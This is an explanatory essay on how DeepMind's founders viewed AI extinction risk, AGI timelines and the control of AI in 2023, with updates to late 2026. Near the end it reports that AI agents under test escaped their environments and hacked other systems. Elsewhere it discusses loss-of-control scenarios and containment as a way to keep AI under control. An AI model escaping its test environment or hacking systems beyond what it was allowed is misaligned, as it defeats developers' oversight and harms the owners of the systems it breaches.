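# Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman on AI risk in 2023

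## The three founders and the extinction statement of May 2023

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the artificial intelligence (AI) company DeepMind in 2010. They aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the mental range of a person, and use it to solve humanity's problems. Google bought the company in 2014. By 2023 ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation, and the three founders, who by then worked for two competing firms, spoke often about the harm it might do. At the end of May that year, all three signed a statement that ranks the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and they continued to build AI after signing it.

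### Careers, posts and terms

Hassabis and Legg met in 2009 as researchers at University College London. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a video game developer before he turned to neuroscience. Legg, a former software engineer, had gone back to university to study AI and, according to a 2023 TIME profile, won a prize for his doctoral thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence". Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis, had a background in activism. He had dropped out of Oxford to help start the Muslim Youth Helpline and had worked on human rights policy with the Mayor of London, according to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2023 for the podcast of the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

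Google paid an estimated $650 million for DeepMind, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. Suleyman ran applied AI there until 2019, when he moved to a policy role at Google's parent company. He had spent years trying, without lasting success, to put DeepMind under outside oversight. He left in 2022 to start Inflection AI with Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. Google's introduction to Hassabis's note to staff, published as *Announcing Google DeepMind*, presented the merger as a way to speed up the company's progress in AI and develop more capable systems safely.

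Each man's post in 2023 affected what he could say. Hassabis was chief executive of the merged Google DeepMind and led the work on Gemini, Google's answer to the models behind ChatGPT, so he spoke for a listed company in a commercial contest. (Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that he held the post until August 2026, when he became Google DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist.) Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, had quit Google in May 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers of AI, which suggests that employees there felt some constraint. Legg was chief AGI scientist and led the team working on the technical safety of AGI. He had more room for personal opinion and sometimes marked it as such, warning an interviewer that his ideas about safety were his own and that colleagues held many others. Suleyman, as chief executive of Inflection, was free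 of Google and could criticize it. But he had raised more than a billion dollars from investors and had a chatbot, Pi, to promote, as well as a book, *The Coming Wave*, from September.

Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that by AGI he meant a machine that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do, and possibly more. He did not think any single test could establish this. He would run a very broad suite of tests, compare the machine with human performance on each, and then invite people to look for an ordinary mental task at which the machine still fails. If they looked hard and found none, he would call it AGI for all practical purposes. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people across most or all cognitive work. Alignment is the task of making an AI system's goals and choices match the values its makers intend.

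The dangers fall into two broad kinds. Misuse is harm done by people who use AI for bad ends. Loss of control is harm done by an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and cannot correct. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) cites risks from the Center for AI Safety's list, including chemical weapons designed with AI, which are a form of misuse, and artificial minds that evolve past human control, which are a form of loss of control.

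### What the statement commits a signer to

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit based in San Francisco, released its *Statement on AI Risk*. The full text reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

Anyone who signs the statement accepts that AI could cause human extinction, that the chance is large enough to act on, and that the world should give the problem a priority comparable to that of pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence contains no probability, date or policy, and it doesn't specify whether extinction would come about through misuse or loss of control. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, wanted it to be brief. He told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that a long menu of proposed interventions would have diluted the message. The brevity also let experts sign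 even if they disagreed about the exact danger or the remedy. The pause letter of March 2023 had demanded much more, asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and executives of the major AI companies did not sign it. More than 350 people signed the new statement, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Because the statement is so broad, it is hard to tell from a signature how worried the signer was. In July 2023 Hassabis discussed his own signature with the journalist Nilay Patel (2023), in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*. He said that he did not think extinction was likely and did not know the timescale, but that people should consider what AI systems might be able to do as AGI came closer. These views are consistent with the statement he had signed.

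All three founders are on the list of signers, although press reports gave the impression that Hassabis was the only one involved. Roose named only him of the three, as did the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The list places Hassabis and Legg among the "AI Scientists" and Suleyman, as chief executive of Inflection AI, among the "Other Notable Figures". CAIS kept adding names after the release, so the current list doesn't show when Suleyman signed. In the Wayback Machine's 31 May copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), Hassabis is third, Legg ninth and Suleyman thirty-sixth, so Suleyman signed before the release or within about a day of it. CAIS checked signatures by email or personal contact, so there is no good reason to doubt that his is genuine.

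Hassabis later explained his reasons for signing more fully to his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby (2026), in *The Infinity Machine*. He had hesitated, and would have liked one more sentence acknowledging how much good AI could do. He signed anyway because he thought credible people ought to contradict the view that there was no risk at all, a view he associated with Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Meta. As Hassabis described it, LeCun's position was that a safe way to build AI must exist and that people would therefore build it that way. Hassabis accepted the first point but objected that nobody yet knew what the safe way was, and that even if LeCun found it, nothing would stop half the world from building AI some other way. He said that the risk was not zero, but that nobody knew the percentage.

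This is a recollection, and Hassabis had an interest in how the story was told. Still, it fits what he told Nilay Patel within six weeks of signing, when he also moved quickly to the benefits for medicine and climate. The only difference is in tone, as he told Mallaby the risk was probably "significant", a word he had not used in July 2023, although a risk can be both unlikely and significant. He also thought the statement had worked, since anyone who cited LeCun against a safety debate would now have to deal with Hinton, Hassabis and the other signers.

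### "Why not just stop?"

The obvious objection to the statement was that if people believe a technology might kill everyone, and are among the few making it, the first precaution open to them is to stop. Within days, PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* asked how so many eminent signers could have overlooked this. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman did not stop, so either they did not really believe the statement or they had some further reason that outweighed it.

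Many critics called the statement marketing. Two months earlier, Brian Merchant, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, had argued that apocalyptic talk helped someone in the position of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sell his product, because a product that might end the world must be powerful. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected that the statement was linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies had earlier asked for rules and then got a say when legislators wrote them. In Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), the journalist Natasha Lomas noted that the signers asked policymakers to work on mitigating risk but did not ask for a pause in development.

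A commercial motive is least convincing as an explanation for Legg's signature. He had worried about the safety of AGI since well before DeepMind existed. He used to raise the subject with job applicants to see how they would react, at a time when, he told TIME, many people found it "completely bonkers", and it is hard to see how that served a commercial purpose. Suleyman, who had a new company and a forthcoming book, is easier to suspect. When he argued for limits on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, he admitted to Wiblin that this was "a bit of a total conflict of interest" for the head of a well-funded AI company. But a sincere warning can still be good for business, and Kantrowitz's suspicion about regulation would hold even if every signer was sincere.

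If they did mean it, the objection stands, and interviewers put versions of it to each of the three.

Hassabis called the conflict between warning and competing "a creative tension". He took seriously Google's slogan of being bold and responsible, which to him meant pursuing the benefits while foreseeing problems early. He thought the social media companies had failed to foresee theirs. He said the systems of 2023 were nowhere near the dangerous kind, and that the next five or ten years were a time for research, above all on better tests of what advanced models can do. He described himself to Mallaby as a "cautious optimist" who expected things to go well "as long as we have the time to do it properly".

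That is a coherent reason for building AI in 2023. A person can believe the statement and keep working if present systems are safe and the dangerous ones are years away. But the argument depends on having those years, and Hassabis was helping to shorten them. In the same July interview he described himself as incredibly competitive and said that his researchers wanted to be first. He has not said that the world had the time he asked for, and his later remarks suggest that it was running short. In February 2025 he told Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep it safe. In June 2026 the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported his worry about a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs. Two months later, in a message about his change of job published by 9to5Google (2026), he wrote that AGI felt "close at hand".

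Dwarkesh Patel asked Legg whether DeepMind, which he had gone into hoping to advance safety, had done more for safety or for capabilities (what AI systems can do). Legg said he did not know. DeepMind had had a safety research group from the start and had published papers for years, which he thought had given the subject some respectability. The subject had lacked it before. DeepMind's first safety hire, in about 2013, had already published on AGI safety, but he would come only part-time because he feared that dropping his capabilities work would hurt his career. Legg also conceded, "I think we have accelerated capabilities," but doubted how much this mattered. DeepMind built AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that changed some people's minds about AI, but it did not create ImageNet, the image collection that drew so much investment into the field. He said that several people often have the same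 good idea at around the same time, and that most of these things would have happened before too long anyway.

This argument has some merit. AGI safety was such a small field in 2013 that one company's support could change it a great deal, whereas thousands of people were already trying to make AI more capable. But Legg himself stressed that he was guessing about a history that did not happen, and he had every reason to hope he was right. Even a small acceleration also matters on Hassabis's view, where safety depends on having enough time. Daniel Colson, who directs the AI Policy Institute, a group that polls Americans about AI, argued to TIME that risks as large as those Legg acknowledged justify halting development now. Legg's doubtful assessment of the past thirteen years does not answer that argument. His main reason for continuing was that he thought the alignment problem could be solved.

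Wiblin pointed out to Suleyman that *The Coming Wave* calls for buying time and slowing down, while Inflection was building one of the world's largest supercomputers and might, within 18 months, train a model with 10 to 100 times the computation of GPT-4. Suleyman replied that a training run of that size was not dangerous in itself. He said the main threat to the stability of states came from the spread of powerful AI to everyone, and he regarded talk of a model escaping and deceiving its makers as a distraction. He added that the geopolitical and scientific incentives to build such models were overwhelming. "Me not participating certainly doesn't reduce the likelihood that these models get developed," he said. By taking part, Inflection had become one of seven companies making voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and he believed that only people who build the latest systems can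 learn to make them safe.

The claim that abstaining would change nothing is plausible for one company of 40 people, but much less so for all the companies that could say the same thing, because together they make up the race. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim about the White House, since Suleyman has to be too small to affect the pace of AI yet large enough to affect its rules. That is possible, but his only evidence was the seat at the table. His argument about spread is also incomplete. In the same conversation, he estimated that open-weight models would stay two to three years behind the best private ones. If so, whoever improves the best private models is also helping to decide what everybody will have two or three years later.

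Suleyman promised, more directly than Hassabis or Legg, to step back from particular capabilities when the time came, and he named autonomy and a model's ability to improve itself. The promise required no change at Inflection at the time, because the company was working on neither capability. Suleyman also did not tell Wiblin how he would know when to step back. *What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman's position on AI*, an August 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rated Inflection much worse than Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind at planning for misaligned AI.

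## What each man feared, how likely and how soon

In 2023, all three founders justified building AI partly by what they expected to happen and when. Only Legg gave precise numbers, and some of those were already more than ten years old.

### Legg's date for AGI

Legg told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2023 that he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He had formed the view in about 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The book convinced him that computing power and the quantity of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. As both grow, an algorithm that can absorb more of them becomes more valuable, so more people look for one. A better algorithm makes extra computers and data more valuable, which attracts investment. Legg expected this feedback to produce learning algorithms that improve with scale. He concluded from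 the trends that during the 2020s developers should be able to train a model on far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. He guessed that big things would start to happen then and eventually lead to AGI.

By 2023 the largest language models had passed that mark, which Legg regarded as the first step. He thought they still lacked some abilities, such as a way to learn specific facts quickly and keep them, as people do with episodic memory, and a way to search through possibilities instead of imitating their training data. But he saw no "big blockers". He told TIME that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, had both thought his date crazy until 2023, when they began to predict human-level AI within five to 20 years.

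Legg was right about the inputs very early. His argument that they would lead to AGI is weaker. A lifetime's worth of data is a natural milestone, but he doesn't show that human-level ability should follow soon after it, and language models need far more text than any person does. He was counting on research to close the gap. When Patel asked what would most likely have gone wrong if AGI had not come by 2029, Legg said he didn't know.

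Patel also read out a blog post from 31 December 2011, in which Legg left his prediction unchanged at "a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025", provided that nothing like a nuclear war happened. A log-normal distribution suits waiting times, which cannot be negative but can be very long. Its curve climbs quickly to a peak and then trails off slowly, so the mode (the single most likely value) comes before the median (the value with even odds on either side), and the mean comes later still. The date with even odds in Legg's prediction was therefore between 2025 and 2028.

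The post contains enough to work that date out, on the assumption that the clock starts in January 2012. The mode is then 13 years and the mean 16. Writing μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the waiting time,

mode = exp(μ − σ²) and mean = exp(μ + σ²/2),

so the mean divided by the mode is exp(3σ²/2). Since 16/13 is about 1.231, σ² is about 0.138 and σ about 0.37. That makes μ about 2.70 and the median, exp(μ), about 14.9 years, which falls near the end of 2026.

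On this curve the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 was about 64% when Legg wrote the post. It had to fall as the years passed without AGI. About 26.4% of the probability lay before late October 2023, when he spoke to Patel, and that part had expired. Of the remaining 73.6 points, 37.3 lay between then and the end of 2028, which gives a chance of about 51%, almost exactly the figure he quoted. (If "by 2028" means before the year begins, the answer is about 42%.)

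The match is less impressive than it looks, because Legg gave a second forecast in 2011. In the interview that TIME cites for his date, he put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no wars or disasters. Those dates also fit a log-normal curve, but a much wider one, with a σ of roughly 0.67. On that curve, after nearly twelve years without AGI, the chance of it arriving by the end of 2028 would have fallen to about 30%. Anyone who started with that forecast and still said 50% in 2023 had raised their estimate of how soon AGI would arrive. TIME reported that Legg had yet to change his mind, but he may have revised his forecast while keeping the same date.

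In the same blog post, Legg made a shorter-range prediction that is easier to check. He expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed. The closest match was probably Gato, a single DeepMind model that could caption images, chat, play video games and control a robot arm. It appeared in 2022, more than two years later than he predicted.

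### Legg's estimates of the danger

The 2028 date refers only to when AGI arrives. Legg also gave two figures about safety that are easy to confuse with it.

In 2011, an interviewer asked Legg how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction. Legg replied that extinction would probably happen eventually, and that technology would likely play a part, but that extinction within a year of something like human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years. On the chance of extinction within a year, he said, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The question assumed that people had built the AI badly, so the range isn't his overall estimate of extinction risk, which would also depend on how likely that was. He called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He also feared that by the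 time mainstream researchers began to worry, companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

In 2023 Legg told TIME there was a 70% chance that he and others would have solved the alignment problem by 2028. He also gave even odds of AGI by then. If the two were independent, the chance of AGI arriving by 2028 without a solution would be 15%. They probably aren't, since rapid progress in AI could give alignment researchers better tools or leave them less time. Unsolved alignment would not make extinction certain either, and a solution protects nobody if a lab ignores it. The 15% is only a rough guide to scale, but a person who holds Legg's numbers cannot treat AGI without a solution as a remote possibility.

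Legg also helped set out how the dangers might change on the way to AGI. *Levels of AGI*, a November 2023 paper he wrote with Meredith Ringel Morris and other colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades general AI systems by comparing them with people. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one reaches the level of the median skilled adult, an "expert" one that of the top tenth, and a "virtuoso" one that of the top hundredth. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper classes ChatGPT as emerging.

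They arranged their table of risks by how much autonomy people give the system. AI that serves as a tool may erode human skills, and AI that acts as a consultant may win too much trust or manipulate people. AI that acts as a collaborator may lead people to treat it as human, and may change society too fast. AI that leads the work while people assist could displace labor on a large scale. Misalignment appears only in the last row, for fully autonomous agents, together with the concentration of power. They expected virtuoso or superhuman systems to make full autonomy possible, but stressed that people would still choose how much autonomy to grant. Companies began selling autonomous agents well before anyone had a general system at that level, so the risks in the last row could begin earlier than the table suggests.

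### Hassabis's refusal to give a number

Hassabis was vaguer about dates than Legg. At a Wall Street Journal event in May 2023, he said AGI could be just a few years away, maybe within a decade. In October, before the British government's AI safety summit, he gave an interview on the dangers of AI. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reported that he wanted the world to treat AI risk as seriously as the climate crisis. Firstpost's *Google UK’s Head of AI thinks it is an existential threat* reported that he was concerned about a superintelligent system that goes rogue and acts maliciously, including by creating bioweapons.

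That summary combines misuse and loss of control. The two could come at very different times, because a person may be able to design a pathogen with AI long before superintelligence exists. Hassabis thought the systems of 2023 were not yet risky but the next few generations might be.

In 2023 Hassabis gave no probability of extinction, telling Nilay Patel only that he did not think it was likely. He explained why in a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. According to *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, he called it "nonsense" to put a probability on the risk, because the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun shows that nobody knows. He still wanted researchers to study the risk long before the eve of AGI.

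Expert disagreement is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but it doesn't justify withholding an estimate, since a forecaster can express the uncertainty with a wide range, as Legg did with "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". "Not likely" is also a rough estimate, but a listener can't tell whether it means one in three or one in a thousand, and those risks would justify very different amounts of caution. Hassabis said the world should prepare even if the risk was relatively small, but he didn't say how small.

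In 2024 he also hoped to have a better answer in five years, by 2029. That seemed to leave time to act on it, but his current dates for AGI suggest it may arrive by then.

### Suleyman's "bonkers distraction"

Suleyman appears to have contradicted himself. In May 2023 he signed the extinction statement. In September he told MIT Technology Review that "the existential-risk stuff has been a completely bonkers distraction", as Confino (2023) reported in *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'*. He said people should discuss "like 101 more practical issues", including privacy, bias, facial recognition and online moderation. Yet in an interview with Wiblin that month, he said he gave "a nontrivial percentage" to some kind of existential threat over a decade.

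His view of timing resolves much of the conflict. He thought misuse was the problem for the next couple of years and autonomy was about ten years away. By autonomy he meant a model that is dangerous in itself because it acts without human control or against it. He saw no evidence that AI was on course for a runaway intelligence explosion. By "ten years" he meant only the medium term. He thought people were really bad at these estimates, and he could sort events only into short term, medium term and very far out, which started at 20 years.

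Suleyman put the rest down to tactics. Near the end of the interview, Wiblin objected that ten years is not long for a problem as hard as misalignment. Suleyman agreed completely and said the field needed ten times as many people, but explained that he had been talking about "the tactics of talking about these things publicly". In his experience, policymakers who heard about superintelligence decided the subject was speculative and not for them. Many had barely heard of AGI but knew about the paperclip machine, a thought experiment in which an AI with the single goal of making paperclips destroys everything else. He found national security officials more sober and thought the way to reach them was to talk about misuse.

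This is a believable account of how to persuade officials, and it makes his remarks about probability consistent, but it doesn't fully explain his remark to MIT Technology Review. If misuse was the argument that worked, he could have used it there too. Instead, his list of practical issues left out biological and chemical weapons, which he told Wiblin he and others had raised with the authorities. Readers could reasonably have concluded that he thought extinction risk was close to nil. Timing also doesn't resolve the conflict over priorities, because it is hard to call extinction risk a global priority and also call public discussion of it a distraction from online moderation.

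Suleyman made a more concrete forecast for the years before his ten-year horizon. Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, argued that chatbots had more or less passed Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine tries to seem human in a text conversation, and that this revealed little about what they could do. His Modern Turing Test gives an AI $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The AI would have to research and design a product, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A person would still open the bank account, approve certain steps and sign the papers. Suleyman thought AI might be able to pass as little as two years later, once developers had improved its memory and its ability to combine many smaller goals into one plan. He called such a system "artificial capable intelligence"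 and placed it between the AI of 2023 and AGI.

Wiblin asked Suleyman how he could expect an AI to be able to run a business within two years but see no need for anyone to slow down for ten. Suleyman replied that the AI would have human help, which he called "minor human oversight". But the person in his test mostly handles formalities, while the AI does the planning and bargaining. In his article, he also expected systems that passed the test to be able to hack rivals and take control of their core systems, and he wanted a conversation and probably a pause before anyone released one. So his two-year forecast already included some of the autonomy that he told Wiblin to expect in the medium term. The autonomy he put ten years away was on a scale that could threaten humanity.

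The test is also hard to score. The two years ended in July 2025, but Suleyman did not specify how much help counts as minor. One success among many attempts might be luck, and if every seller had such an AI, competition would soon eliminate the profit.

### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Hassabis has brought his forecast for AGI forward several times this year. In April 2026 he thought it very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻). By October he was saying two to three. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, works this out as roughly 2028 or 2029, but warns that outlets disagree about his earlier figures. The new range still fits the "few years, maybe within a decade" he gave in May 2023. It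 fits less well with his remark in July 2023 that the next five or ten years were a time for research, because that time would end after five or six.

Legg now distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, which is close to what he called AGI in 2023. Full AGI can achieve everything the human mind can, including new scientific theories. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* (2025) reported that in December 2025 he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. In November 2026 the news site Digg reported that his provisional estimate for minimal AGI before 2028 had risen to 65%.

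Legg's current figure must rest on what he has seen AI do since 2011, because his old curve cannot account for the rise. The narrower of the two 2011 distributions reaches its median this month and, if AGI has not yet arrived, gives it only about a 15% chance of arriving before the start of 2028.

Hassabis's and Legg's dates also refer to different things. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and one test he proposes is whether an AI that knows only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. That is much closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI. On the schedule Legg gave in December 2025, full AGI would come in the early 2030s. Hassabis, who was the vaguer of the two in 2023, now appears to expect it sooner than Legg does. Google DeepMind also described AGI as close when it launched the DeepMind Institute in September 2026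 to study what comes after AGI, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026).

Both men work for a company that gains when people believe this, but the recent record of such forecasts is fairly good. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that expert forecasters, AI researchers and the public had mostly expected too little. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18. The same multiplier would turn Hassabis's two to three years into two to nine. This applies Todd's finding well beyond the period he scored, but it is a good reason not to treat 2028 or 2029 as a deadline.

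Suleyman was right to expect misuse first. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. It said some of the attackers relied on cheap open models, and it found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, though not new in kind. Hassabis's warning about the next few generations of models also looks sound, at least on cyberattacks. Legg had said less about the near term. He told Patel to expect some misuse but mostly "loads of great applications".

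Suleyman's ten-year horizon for autonomy has held up less well. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The agents were being tested by their own developers, so under his division the incidents count as autonomy rather than criminal misuse. They came about three years after he made that division. They do not refute him outright, because his ten years referred to an existential threat and nobody has described these escapes as one. But he had also told Wiblin that agents able to use arbitrary tools and make decisions without human oversight would raise the chance of the "10-year event" coming early. By that standard, he should now expect it before 2033.

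## Alignment or containment: how they thought AI could be kept under control

In 2023 Hassabis mostly asked AI developers to be careful about what they released. Suleyman wanted society to keep control of the technology as a whole, which he called containment. Legg wanted engineers to build systems that would make ethical decisions by themselves.

### Hassabis and caution before release

In Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (January 2023), Hassabis said, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," referring to Facebook's old motto. He compared AI developers to experimentalists, many of whom do not realize that the material they are handling is dangerous. He was considering releasing DeepMind's own chatbot, Sparrow, that year, but only as a private test. The company first wanted Sparrow to do things that ChatGPT could not, such as cite its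 sources.

DeepMind was less careful with its research. In early 2022 it published a study called Chinchilla, which showed that many of the industry's best models had wasted computing power in training and explained how to get more capability from the same amount. The company's ethics board discussed whether publishing it would be unethical, because less scrupulous firms could use the method. DeepMind went ahead, partly because, as Hassabis told Time, "we weren't the only people to know". He may have been right, but a lab can say the same of most discoveries, and it won't slow a race much if it publishes whenever a rival might have the same idea. Hassabis added that AI companies might soon have to stop publishing so openly.

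Hassabis has since put more weight on outside checks. In May 2026 he favored regular independent evaluations of what models can do, according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026). He expected the next era of AI to bring agents that could book a week's vacation across 20 websites or carry out a drug-development program. An evaluation can reveal that such an agent is dangerous, but someone still has to make it safe, and some developers will avoid the evaluation if they can.

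### The argument of *The Coming Wave*

*The Coming Wave*, which Suleyman wrote with the writer and publisher Michael Bhaskar, is about the problem that a careful developer cannot control what other developers do. It first argues from history that nearly every basic technology has become cheaper and easier to use and has spread across the world, often in ways its inventor did not foresee. Thomas Edison meant the phonograph to preserve people's thoughts and help the blind, and was dismayed that most people used it for music. Suleyman and Bhaskar count 24 earlier general-purpose technologies, and say that attempts to contain such technologies, like the Ottoman Empire's restrictions on printing, have largely failed.

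They then argue that AI and synthetic biology (the design of new organisms or the redesign of existing ones) will be even harder to hold back. Both have uses almost everywhere and improve very fast, and AI increasingly acts without human direction. Both also let a few people do damage that once required an army. Suleyman recalls a seminar where a professor described DNA synthesizers that cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and fit on a bench in a garage. The professor concluded that one person probably already "has the capacity to kill a billion people". The chapter offers no further evidence for that figure. Reviewing *The Coming Wave* in Strategic Studies Quarterly, the US Air Force captain Brad Worley complained that the book lacks any detailed discussion of synthetic biology.

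Suleyman and Bhaskar do not expect anyone to stop developing the technology. Governments fear falling behind rival states, companies could make enormous profits, and researchers are used to sharing what they find. A government could still try to force a halt, but Suleyman and Bhaskar think that would be dangerous too. A state that fears an engineered pandemic may put everyone under constant surveillance, and a society that bans new technology tends, in their view, to stagnate and eventually collapse. They call this the dilemma, and they hope for a "narrow path" between catastrophe and dystopia.

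To stay on that path, people need containment. Suleyman (2025), in *From the Page*, an extract from the book's third chapter, defines it as "the overarching ability to control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies", whether engineers are still working on them or people already use them. This ability comes in degrees, which softens the contradiction between the titles of the first chapter, "Containment Is Not Possible", and the thirteenth, "Containment Must Be Possible". The history in the book suggests that societies rarely stop a useful technology for good, but they may still be able to slow one down. Even so, "must be possible" expresses a need without showing that anyone can meet it. Suleyman and his co-author admit that nobody yet has a plan for controlling the wave, and Suleyman writes that he would like nothing more than to be proved wrong about how hard it is.

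### The ten steps and their critics

The last chapter before the epilogue proposes ten steps, which start with the engineers who build the technology and widen to all of society. Suleyman did not think regulation alone would be enough. Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* quotes him calling regulation "the classic pessimism-averse answer". Pessimism aversion is his name for the habit of looking away from frightening prospects.

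| Step | What it would do | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical safety | Fund safety research on the scale of the Apollo program, test advanced systems hard before release, and build a fail-safe off switch | Researchers, with money from governments and companies |
| 2. Audits | Verify that safety measures work, partly by attacking systems to find their faults | Auditors and testers, with access from the developers |
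| 3. Choke points | Slow development where a few firms dominate advanced chips or cloud computing, so that regulators and defenders gain time | Governments and those firms |
| 4. Makers | Build controls in from the start, and bring critics in to help build | Developers and their critics |
| 5. Businesses | Create companies whose structure ties profit to a social purpose | Founders, owners and investors |
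| 6. Government | Develop technology and expertise inside the state, license advanced AI, record the harm it does, and tax automation | National governments |
| 7. Alliances | Agree on common limits, as states did for nuclear weapons, and set up an audit authority | Governments together |
| 8. Culture | Share failures quickly and make precaution a professional habit | Scientists and engineers |
| 9. Movements | Press everyone above to act | The public |
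| 10. Coherence | Make the other nine steps reinforce one another | Everyone above |

Most of these steps can at best slow AI down or catch its faults. Extra time helps only if somebody uses it to make the systems safe, so the plan depends heavily on technical safety work, much of which is alignment research.

Mitcham and Fuchs, in *AI's Wave*, found the case against containment compelling but considered many of the proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic". They mainly criticized the proposed Apollo program for AI safety. Following the economist Richard R. Nelson, they contrasted putting a man on the moon with raising people out of poverty, and they thought an international safety program would be much more like the fight against poverty. Apollo also had a clear end point, and nobody has agreed on one for AI safety. The comparison is a little unfair to the research, since money can buy more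 testing, but it fits the treaties and the change of culture well.

Mitcham and Fuchs also asked who would do all this. Suleyman writes throughout of what "we" must do, but admits that no such "we" exists. His answer, "let's build one", restates the difficulty. Mitcham and Fuchs wondered whether he was showing some pessimism aversion himself.

Worley called most of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of the bureaucracy and cost. He also thought the book exaggerated the threat, which would make their failure less serious. *Keeping AIs in Their Box*, in Diplomatic Courier, found the steps "generally sensible". Both verdicts can be true, since ten sensible steps may still be too many for the world to take together. The book concedes much of this, saying that no step is enough alone and that the work never ends, because a single misstep could be fatal.

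Suleyman's own career is evidence against relying on new kinds of company. He told Wiblin that it took two years to set up an outside ethics board at Google, with nine independent members and no legal power to block anything. The board fell apart within about a week, after a campaign against one member over past remarks about gay and transgender people. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then became reluctant to go ahead with a bolder plan to make DeepMind a "global interest company" with a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions affected. A founder inside the company could not keep even a powerless board going, so persuasion alone will probably not change how AI companies work.

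### Legg's System 2 plan

Legg was less confident in limits. He told Patel that with a really capable system, "trying to somehow contain it or limit it is probably not a winning strategy". He thought its makers would have to give it ethical values from the start.

Legg thought the usual methods of 2023, which adjusted a model's answers according to ratings from people or another AI, were too weak to keep AI under control. He compared them to training yourself out of a bad habit. This helps, but it corrects the model in only some of the enormous variety of situations it can face. He borrowed the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms System 1, for fast, instinctive thinking, and System 2, for slow, deliberate thinking. A language model that gives its first answer is using something like System 1, and Legg wanted to add a System 2.

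Legg (2023), in *System Two Safety*, a short talk from that December, set a modest target. A safe AGI should be at least as ethical as a competent, highly ethical person, who would not, he pointed out, try to turn the world into paperclips. He argued that any such system needs three properties:

- a world model at least as good as a person's, including an understanding of people and their ethics
- robust reasoning, also at human level or better
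- a clear specification of the values it should follow

A powerful agent will make dangerous mistakes if it misunderstands the world or reasons badly, and it will follow unspecified values if its makers don't specify any. Legg thought it plausible that future models would understand the world and reason well enough within a few years. He did not think specifying values would be too hard either, if people want fairly normal ones, because the model will already have learned what those are and its makers only have to point to them. In his plan, once a system fully has good understanding, good reasoning and well-specified values, its makers put it in a loop that makes it consider the ethics of its options before it acts. He stressed that the plan would not work with anything less.

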